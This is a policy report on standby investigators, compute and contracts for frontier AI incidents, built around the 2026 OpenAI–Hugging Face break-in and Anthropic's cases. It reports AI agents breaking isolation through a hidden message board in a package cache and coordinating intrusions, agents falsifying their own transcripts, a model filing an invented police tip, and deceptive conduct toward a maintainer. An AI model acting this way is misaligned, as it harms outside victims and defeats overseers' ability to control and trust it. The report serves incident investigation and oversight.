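# Standby Response Capacity for Frontier AI Incidents: Registries of Auditors, Forensic Teams and Secure Compute

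## What standby capacity for AI incidents means and what exists now

Standby capacity for AI incidents means having outside investigators, computing power and contracts ready before an AI system does serious damage, so that the investigators can start examining the evidence without first negotiating access to it. Similarly, a town pays for a fire crew and engine whether or not there is a fire. For frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems, this arrangement is so far only a proposal.

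Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) took unauthorised actions during training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, estimates that the true number is above 80 and that about half of the cases reached somebody outside the developer. The higher figure is the co-founder's own tally, and his company sells security, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

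### What counts as an incident

A frontier AI incident is an event in which a highly capable AI system causes serious harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes the limits its operator set. An official US definition has covered some of these incidents since 16 October 2026, when three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because President Trump ordered the change on 29 September, as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

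According to a legal commentary in the National Law Review, the agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures that set the scope of the task or maintain human oversight, including implicit ones. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

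An ordinary cyber incident targets a system or the information on it, whereas in a control incident the AI system causes the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery without permission, writes to outsiders or makes unauthorised payments.

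In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents sometimes acted in ways they had not been instructed to. Scientific American reported that the institute counted 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs with seven models. In the clearest case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved in a sustained and potentially deceptive way toward a real person, a code maintainer, who rejected what the agent offered. The institute found no evidence of harm, and the agents did not break out of a closed environment, because it had deliberately given them internet access. Whether such an episode is "significant" enough to meet the federal definition is a matter of judgment.

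The agencies do not count an agent's actions as "uninstructed" if it obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page (a prompt injection), or if somebody has deliberately built a backdoor into the model. Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that this leaves a blind spot, since the affected company suffers the same intrusion whether or not the agent was instructed.

Limiting a standby scheme to control incidents would also be difficult in practice, because nobody can tell a hijacked agent from one that went astray by itself without first going through its inputs and logs. Responders would often have to classify an incident before they could investigate it. Planning for the broader category is safer, and it also covers deliberate misuse, which NIST's own planning treats as a matter for incident response. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, separated attacks in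 which AI is the object from incidents in which it is the subject, and put both malfunction and misuse, such as criminal help with a bioweapon, in the second group.

### Reporting, containing, investigating, auditing

People use "incident response" for several jobs that need different staff and run on different clocks.

Reporting is a one-way notification in which the developer tells an authority, usually within a fixed time, that something has happened. Containing means stopping the damage by shutting down the agents, revoking the passwords and access keys they obtained, and rebuilding the machines they touched. The developer's engineers and the victims' security staff do this in real time, starting before any outsider who has to travel or sign paperwork can help.

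Investigating an incident means establishing what the system did, how far it got and why. Auditing means checking a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

Standby capacity is for investigating incidents. It may also help, to a limited extent, with containment and reporting. An investigator who finds a second group of misbehaving agents helps to contain them, and a first report to a regulator will have little detail until somebody has worked out what to include. Routine audits don't need standby capacity because both sides can plan them months ahead, though the same firms may do both audits and incident investigations.

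Official schemes tend to treat investigation as part of another activity, so it is easy to miss. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, has separate headings for the three activities in its title but none for investigation. The October practices put collecting and analyzing evidence under "Respond", next to shutdown.

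It is reasonable to make the containment team responsible for preserving evidence, as long as the team does that before rebuilding anything. The agencies ask developers both to preserve the environments in which an incident took place and to rebuild compromised ones, and an engineer who rebuilds first may wipe the record. The team also has a potential conflict of interest, because its members work for the company whose controls failed.

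The Forum does warn in its slides, "Avoid assuming reporting mandates substitute for response capability." A law that obliges a company to send a form within days doesn't produce anybody able to examine the model.

### People, compute and legal terms

Each of the three parts of standby capacity takes time to arrange from scratch, and the evidence may not last that long. Brandy Wityak, who handles complex cases at the security firm LevelBlue, said in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026) that logs begin to roll over as soon as an incident occurs. Clients have told her firm, three days after it asked for logs, that they could not find them or had never kept them. Her cases involve employees using AI tools without approval, not incidents at frontier laboratories, but logs roll over in the same way at any company an agent might break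 into.

The laboratories' delays have been far longer than three days. According to TechRadar, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after one of its agents breached a government system, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach of three companies. If a victim keeps its logs for 90 days, which the article gives as typical, an 84-day delay leaves six days to secure them. Standby capacity could not have shortened the 84 days, because investigators can't be called until someone notices or discloses the incident. But it could let them spend the remaining six days collecting evidence instead of negotiating contracts.

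Investigating an AI incident takes people who know both forensics and frontier models. Conventional forensic investigators reconstruct a break-in from network logs, access records and files. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) argues that this training carries over badly to a compromised model, where no clean log entry shows the tampering and the only evidence is subtle, statistical shifts in the outputs. The article is about attacks on models, but part of the difficulty also applies to control incidents. An AI system may behave differently under near-identical conditions, so investigators struggle to reproduce what it did. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that this problem came up at a NIST workshop in May. Investigators must also be checked for competence, security and business ties to the developer, and none of these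 checks is quick in a crisis.

**Compute.** The October practices call for developers to preserve the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), intermediate checkpoints from training, and logs that include actions the system's controls rejected. To learn much from the weights, investigators have to run the model, probably many times. They need hardware that is big enough for a frontier system and has no connection to the internet, because the model may already have gained internet access. The developer owns suitable machines but is also the party under investigation.

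The agencies also advise cross-checking key facts with AI models from outside the family that caused the incident, and those models need somewhere to run too. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, asks in its readiness self-check whether a victim could switch to capacity it controls "without a procurement cycle" if a model provider refused to process the victim's evidence during an incident. An organisation that has reserved no capacity presumably could not.

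**Legal terms.** A call-out agreement is a contract, signed before any incident, that sets what investigators may see, what they must keep confidential, what they may publish, who is liable and what the work costs. Such terms are rare even in ordinary AI contracts, and Legal 500 warns that these contracts may contain nothing on forensic cooperation. One incident can also involve several companies. In the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent got into accounts at four outside services, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Second Agent Incident Expands The Conversation*.

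The publication clause is likely to be the hardest to agree on. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that the October practices do not mention legal privilege, the rule that keeps certain lawyer-client material out of court. They advise companies to run investigations under counsel's direction where appropriate to preserve it. That is sound advice for a company that expects a lawsuit, but it works against the purpose of bringing in outsiders, because a developer can withhold privileged findings from everyone else. The two sides can negotiate over this for weeks, and that delay does much less harm before an incident than after one. Saul (2026), who runs the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers through security incidents, told the NIST workshop that teams respond well because they did the dull preparatory work beforehand, not because they are faster.

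### What exists in late 2026

Incident reporting has advanced furthest. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergency preparedness, lists California, New York and the European Union as the jurisdictions that require it. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a Mondaq article from April 2026. The Future Society also says that no US federal plan covers what happens after a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Bills before Congress include the FRONTIER Act of July 2026. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) describes the bill as combining independent audits with incident reporting.

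Federal guidance is voluntary. Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025) describes a January 2025 CISA playbook for sharing threat information between companies and government. The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 go further. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want developers to work with independent external auditors on their controls and detection methods, and to share control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA. Developers now have official advice to keep the evidence and report what happened. The commentary in the National Law Review also recommends forensic auditing by an independent third party, but neither account mentions a team kept ready to do that work.

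The closest federal policy comes to standby capacity is a mention of "fly-away kits" in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In cybersecurity, these are portable sets of equipment that a response team takes to the site. The plan tells NIST to include AI in the standards and technical capabilities of incident response teams, and gives the kits as an example. NIST has since published a road map that covers new response guidance and work on logging and forensic evidence, but MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* notes that it sets no deadlines.

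Government institutes have some of the right people. The American one has changed its name twice, and all three names are still in use. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to a NIST staff presentation. After the executive order of September 2026 it became CAISSI, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order changes the vocabulary but not existing statutes or the range of technologies they cover.

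CAISI's role is to be the industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that by May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its testers and its access to unreleased models make it an obvious candidate for incident work, but NIST does not list investigating incidents among its tasks, and access to a model for testing does not necessarily give it access to the company's logs and staff after an incident.

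Evaluators invited by the developers have done the investigating. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, examined the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, another non-profit, and then began on Anthropic's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who would work inside the company. Under Anthropic's plan, their access would be comparable to an employee's. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Embedded evaluators might already be present when an incident occurs, unlike a team called in afterwards. The companies still have considerable control over what the outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public, and Anthropic concedes that nobody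 has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

Other countries do not seem to be further along. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses, and emergency response and post-incident review were among the most evident gaps.

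A search of news coverage found no registry (a maintained list of vetted investigators and compute providers) in operation for frontier AI incidents, and no scheme that pays such people a retainer to stay available. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a developer may already be paying a forensic firm to stay on call, and neither would have much reason to announce it.

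## How the 2026 incidents were investigated without standby capacity

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI agreed terms with outside investigators only after the attack was over. The company had been testing its agents' hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, the two non-profits that examined the agents' behaviour, published their findings and a dated log of their work in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The log shows how long each step took and what delayed it.

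### Where the 44 days went

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, the day of their last meaningful attack, and METR published its report on 26 August. In the table, the 16 and 20 July dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the others come from METR.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since previous step | Days since last attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Last meaningful attack; Hugging Face cuts off access | – | 0 |
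| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 3 | 3 |
| 20 July | OpenAI recognises that its own agents were probably responsible | 4 | 7 |
| 29 July | OpenAI agrees terms with METR and Redwood; first visit begins that evening | 9 | 16 |
| 5 August | Second visit begins | 7 | 23 |
| 15 August | Third visit begins | 10 | 33 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports | 11 | 44 |

OpenAI did not know about the incident for the first seven days, so nobody would have given a standby team access. But the evidence was already at risk. After 13 July the agents went on to compromise parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and by 19 July they had administrator permissions on the system that held their message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages before the copy was made, but could not rule it out.

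Another nine days passed before OpenAI and the investigators had an agreement. Standby capacity could have saved at most those nine days. Some of that time presumably went to containing the agents and some to deciding whom to invite and on what terms. A contract signed in advance would have eliminated only the time spent on those decisions.

Once the two sides had agreed, mobilisation took hours. The investigators started work at 6.30 pm on the same day.

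The investigators could start so quickly partly because they had already done some of the preparation. On 28 July METR had published a post on how to investigate AI agents after an incident, and six of the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI a day later closely match questions in that post. The Decoder reported that METR wanted companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR had also worked with OpenAI on a pilot exercise, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all gave it access to their most capable internal models. A team with no draft questions and no history with OpenAI would probably have needed longer, so the Hugging Face timeline is closer to a best case than to an average one.

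The investigators were on OpenAI's premises for only six of the 28 days between the agreement and publication. They waited about ten more days for OpenAI's comments on a draft, counting the four waits that ended in feedback (1 to 2, 7 to 12, 19 to 20 and 21 to 24 August). During the longest wait, OpenAI also checked one of METR's analyses and collected more data. The investigators spent the rest of the month writing and settling what further evidence they could have.

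### Three investigators and six days

METR sent two staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as a contractor. OpenAI initially planned for the team to spend two days on site, then invited them back twice. Over the three visits, the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, most of them during the first visit.

The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and the copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR considered often unreliable.

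METR charged no fee, as is its policy for independent assessments, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That figure indicates what a non-profit might have to pay for computing if the developer did not donate it. The full cost of such an investigation would also include the investigators' pay and the time of OpenAI's staff. The donation also meant that the investigators depended on the company under investigation for their main analytical tool. OpenAI's safety filters for hacking-related content initially interfered with the analysis, which could proceed properly only after OpenAI gave the team a model version without them.

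Six days was too short for the team to use all its material. It ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour, but had no time to read much of the output from three of them. The transcripts also did not show when each action took place, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the timings with the time and computing available. The investigators had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to look up the time. OpenAI retrieved 20 exact times so they could test this method.

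The investigators did part of the writing after leaving the building, when they no longer had access to the evidence and could not make some checks. In one case they could not confirm that an agent had run an experiment it seemed ready to run. In another, they had seen many similar examples of a behaviour but had not collected them before leaving.

### What OpenAI let them investigate

The agreement of 29 July limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question.

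OpenAI also set the period, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model had first gained administrator access to the software server on 26 June, and that the period ended on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. These dates excluded two related episodes that OpenAI had described publicly. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

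Several subjects were off limits regardless of date. METR could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise went, or whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also could not investigate whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. It left aside three topics from its 28 July post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigation therefore covered the agents' conduct and very little of OpenAI's.

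Two limits on access narrowed the investigation further. An unreleased internal model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and the investigators could not query it. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. This is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it ruled out experiments on the model that mattered most. The team also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. It could request datasets, and OpenAI often supplied them, but OpenAI extracted the data itself. METR therefore had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted, though it noticed no signs of redaction.

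OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report to OpenAI. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text noted it. Such a statement is useful because readers cannot otherwise tell whether a redaction hides something important to the conclusions.

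OpenAI published its own report on the same day, but METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, so where the two agree, they are not always independent evidence.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first evening, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts, for a total of roughly 285, and the full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day of the visit. In the draft it submitted on 1 August, METR wrote that it could not draw confident conclusions because it did not know how OpenAI had put the datasets together or how much they left out.

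Two days later METR proposed a broader set of data. It described the proposal as optional and said it was willing to proceed with the existing data if it could state the gaps clearly. OpenAI preferred to use the existing data because assembling the complete records would have taken substantially longer.

A test that METR ran around the second visit changed this. METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. With a complete set of transcripts, it should have found nearly every author. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of them. The sample was small, and OpenAI later found three more authors by searching harder. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly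 30% of agent activity. On 12 August it gave METR this estimate and invited the team back to work with a more complete set.

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that helped in ways nobody has yet recognised. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simple text search for agents that had used the message board, similar to the method METR had outlined. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. METR repeated its test on the combined set, tracing 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and identifying a likely author for nearly all the rest. METR estimates that the final data cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

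After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the larger data set, it could see which agents had written and read particular messages, and so work out how their joint projects had developed. The investigators discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of these projects, was an agent that had organised much of the others' work. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

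If the investigation had ended after two days, as first planned, the public would have had a much weaker account. Mobilisation time, measured up to when investigators begin work on the evidence, looks excellent in this case. But the team waited until 15 August, 17 days after the agreement, for a nearly complete set of transcripts. A standby scheme that only brought investigators in sooner would not have shortened this longer delay.

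### Investigators who need to be invited back

METR disclosed that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies and that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It acknowledged that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive claims. Readers still cannot tell which passages would have been more direct if METR did not rely on developers for future access.

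Critics have complained more about OpenAI than about the investigators. They object that the company insisted on very restrictive terms and then took credit for an independent investigation. They would prefer a neutral body with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. If companies do not accept this voluntarily, the critics say, legislators should consider requiring it for incidents above a set severity.

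The critics are right about scope. METR's terms did not allow it to judge whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner, whether its safeguards were adequate or whether its fixes were likely to work. Hugging Face, and any company that might be affected next, would want to know all three. The critics' complaint about access to evidence is weaker. OpenAI added data during the first visit and again for the third, eventually shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and let METR explain publicly what it had not seen.

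There is also a good case for early access on a company's own terms. METR considers it very valuable to involve independent researchers while the developer is still working out what happened, and called the exercise an "excellent precedent". Some evidence supports this view. METR's sampling test showed that the selected transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI collected a fuller set while its own investigation was still running. Stricter demands in July might have led to a better investigation, but they might also have led to none, because OpenAI was free to refuse.

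That freedom is also the main weakness of a voluntary arrangement. OpenAI preferred not to assemble the wider data on 3 August. It offered much of it on 12 August, but METR could not have compelled it to. Terms signed before an incident could specify who decides when the evidence is complete, but so far this is only a proposal.

### Who investigated the other incidents

In the other well-documented cases of 2026, the company or institute that ran the test did the first investigation itself. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by reviewing the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

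Anthropic went from starting its investigation to disclosure in nine days, which is fast, but the speed left the review incomplete. Its AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts missed some that belonged in the review. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization, and it contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported no further case as severe.

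Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and Claude appeared to think its targets were simulated. After a longer assessment, it put more of the blame on the models, concluding that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite possible harm. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

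Some of the evidence for the new explanation came from experiments in which Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed what they could see, and observed whether they behaved differently. When Anthropic made the real-world setting clearer to Claude Mythos 5, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. METR could not run comparable experiments on OpenAI's main model. Given what Anthropic learned from its own, this was a serious limit on how well METR could explain the agents' behaviour. Anthropic has also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers can test its interpretation.

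Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test run by the UK's AI Security Institute, which is independent of Anthropic but had designed the test and deliberately given the model internet access. The institute reported the incident on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and Anthropic planned its own analysis. An outside investigator would have had to examine the institute's decisions too, even though a public institute with skilled staff would otherwise be an obvious choice to investigate a developer's incident.

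In October Anthropic disclosed further cases from its transcript review, in which its agents had tried to break into or interfere with federal, state and local government websites in the US. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* also reports that a Claude model filled in a Philadelphia police form with an invented tip about an unsolved killing. The police had flagged the tip, dated 18 July, as spam. Anthropic found these cases itself, then notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

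It is not yet known whether Google and Meta brought in outsiders for the cases they disclosed. This comparison relies on OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute, which have published unusually full accounts and may not be typical.

### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

On 31 August, 32 days after its first disclosure, Anthropic said that it was planning an independent review with METR. OpenAI had signed an agreement eight days after its own first disclosure. Part of the difference may be because METR, a small non-profit, was busy with the OpenAI report for most of August. If so, two incidents were enough to create a queue for its reviews.

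In September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic said that the initial period is eight weeks, that the parties can extend it, and that it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. As described, this is a much broader inquiry than the one at OpenAI, where the company fixed the dates and the first plan allowed two days.

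METR's general access to Anthropic grew the following month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

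Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits. After an incident, the exception for privileged information could cover much of an internal investigation run through the company's lawyers.

These terms were a recent concession. Reuters reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. METR had worked under such control before. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's risks from the company's internal report alone, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

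Even so, Anthropic redacted nothing from that review. It redacted far more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, for which METR had much deeper access. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. The redactions probably differed because people who read one company document learn little that the company would want to hide. Better access leaves investigators better informed, but it does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence.

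The November study is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* No findings from that investigation appear to be public as of early November 2026. An eight-week investigation starting in September would end between late October and late November, or later if extended, so the report may not be due yet.

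## Choosing and vetting auditors and investigators

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to METR after their 2026 incidents. METR was a sensible choice, but neither company had a list of vetted alternatives. Without one, a developer whose first choice is busy has to look for another team while the evidence ages. Anyone compiling a registry in advance has to decide which skills to look for, which ties to developers to tolerate, how well investigators must protect what they learn, and how many teams to sign up.

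### The skills an investigation needs

OpenAI used two kinds of outside help in July. METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour, while the security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check what the models had done on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected other companies. CrowdStrike had been involved since the early days of the response, according to OpenAI (2026).

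Model behaviour analysts work out why an AI system acted as it did and whether it would do so again under other conditions. They read transcripts, search large numbers of them and, where they can run the model, repeat an episode with one detail changed. They also need to question whether the data is accurate, as a statistician would. METR found that the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face case showed a different command from the one the agent had run. An analyst who trusted them would have reported actions that never took place.

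Cyber forensic investigators copy disks and logs without altering them, trace the route of an intrusion and reverse-engineer malicious software. Many companies sell this service, so their skills should be the easiest to find.

Engineers who know how developers train and run models are scarcer, but a team needs one, as the agents' message board shows. The agents communicated by creating directories in the cache of Artifactory, the software store from which they installed packages, using only their permissions for installing software. To see how supposedly isolated agents could find each other there, an investigator has to know how a laboratory supplies software to thousands of agents at once. The same person should be able to recognise a broken test. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that nobody could have solved, because the specified weakness did not allow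 a break-in. Outsiders seldom have this knowledge unless they have worked at a frontier developer, which causes much of the independence problem.

Some incidents will need a biologist, a chemist or a specialist in power grids. If a model may have helped somebody work on a pathogen, the most important question is whether its instructions would have worked, and an AI researcher can't answer that. A registry could list these specialists individually, since it would be wasteful to keep a whole biology team waiting for a rare case.

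The team also needs a lawyer who knows the law of evidence and doesn't represent the developer. The lawyer makes sure a court or regulator could later rely on the material. That means documenting who held each item and when (the chain of custody), and keeping privileged and personal data apart from the rest.

Hardly any organisation has all of this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the parts it can't do. This arrangement also suits investigations, provided that the lead and the specialists sign their subcontracts before an incident, so that the lead doesn't spend the first week hiring.

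### What a registry entry should record

The payment card industry (PCI) already vets investigators in this way. Its standards body, which the large card companies founded, keeps a list of firms that may investigate thefts of card data. ERMProtect's *PCI PFI Retainer Program* (2026), a sales flier from one of those firms, puts their number at about 20 worldwide.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs)* (2019) requires applicant firms to submit evidence of their skills: two redacted investigation reports from the last 18 months, references from two organisations they have investigated within the past year, and proof that they already work with the relevant police units. Firms must also carry at least $5 million of professional liability insurance and run yearly background checks on their investigators. A serious criminal conviction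 automatically disqualifies a candidate.

An AI registry couldn't copy the first two requirements yet, because so few people have investigated an AI incident. It could accept published model evaluations instead, or give applicants a practice case with a known answer. The table shows what an entry might contain, based on the card industry's requirements and adapted to the problems of the 2026 incidents. No organization has adopted this format.

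| Field | What to record | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Named people, what each has done, specialist domains, languages | Past reports, references, a practice case |
| Clearance | Background checks, government clearances, nationality where export controls apply | Yearly renewal |
| Conflicts | Shares, past jobs, job offers, contracts, donated credits and model access, listed by developer | Signed declaration, updated at each call-out |
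| Availability | Number of complete teams that can work at the same time, and any months when they can't | Comparison of names across entries |
| Response time | Hours to answer a call, to begin remotely and to arrive on site | Unannounced test calls |
| Security | Where the team keeps evidence, who can reach it, past breaches | Testing by an outside security firm |

The registry entry should list conflicts separately for each developer because a team that can't investigate OpenAI may still be suitable to investigate Google. Nationality matters because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and a host body would want to know this before it sends someone.

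A registry needs to name individual investigators because counting organisations overstates how many are available. METR and Redwood Research would count as two entries, but together they supplied only one team at OpenAI. If both had listed Redwood's investigator without naming him, a host body might have promised him to two developers in the same week.

A registry needs more than one standard for response time. The card industry requires its investigators to staff a telephone line around the clock, to be able to send a team within 24 hours of notice, and to start work at the breached company within five business days of signing a contract. These requirements don't show how often firms meet them. A listing also expires after a year unless the firm renews it. AI registries should probably require renewal at least once a year, because one resignation can remove a team's only training engineer.

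### Who hires the investigator, and who may not be hired

A company that loses card data generally chooses its own investigator from the list and pays the bill. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program Guide* (2021) leaves the company and the investigator to agree on the price. This looks similar to OpenAI's arrangement with METR, but the breached company has far less control. The investigator decides the scope and which evidence is relevant. It sends a preliminary report to the affected card brands and banks, as well as to the company, within five business days. The card brands set the deadline for hiring an investigator and may hire one themselves.

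The 2019 rules also forbid any contract that lets the company change or approve the findings, delay the work, or withhold staff and resources that the investigator reasonably needs. OpenAI's terms would have broken these rules on several points, since OpenAI set the questions and the dates and could redact any non-public information.

The same rules are strict about previous work. A firm may not investigate a company if it has assessed that company's compliance with the card industry's main security standard within the past three years. A breach may mean that the assessor missed something, and the assessor would then be investigating its own mistake. Nor may a firm investigate a company that uses its products or services, with a short list of exceptions:

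- earlier investigation work;
- preparing the contract;
- obtaining network plans;
- obtaining site maps and entry passes;
- taking part in incident exercises.

Apart from its first item, this list describes standby preparation fairly well. An investigator can get to know a company in all these ways without working on the defences that later fail. An AI scheme could adopt the list with few changes, perhaps adding a description of how the developer stores transcripts and model checkpoints.

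The PCI Security Standards Council's *Are PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs) permitted to enter into retainer-type agreements* (2017) also allows retainers, as long as the investigator still meets the independence requirements. ERMProtect offers a retainer with no annual fee. The client gets a signed contract and discounted rates, and pays only if it needs an investigation. This settles the legal terms, but a firm that earns nothing while it waits has little reason to keep staff available.

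The card industry has since relaxed its independence rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Notable Updates Published to the PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program*, published after April 2024, announced "more flexible" requirements, under which investigators attest to their independence case by case and disclose any actual or perceived conflict in each report. The council credited feedback from the investigators, who may have shown that the old rules were unworkable or may simply have wanted more business. The 2019 text is therefore better read as an example of a strict rule than as the current one.

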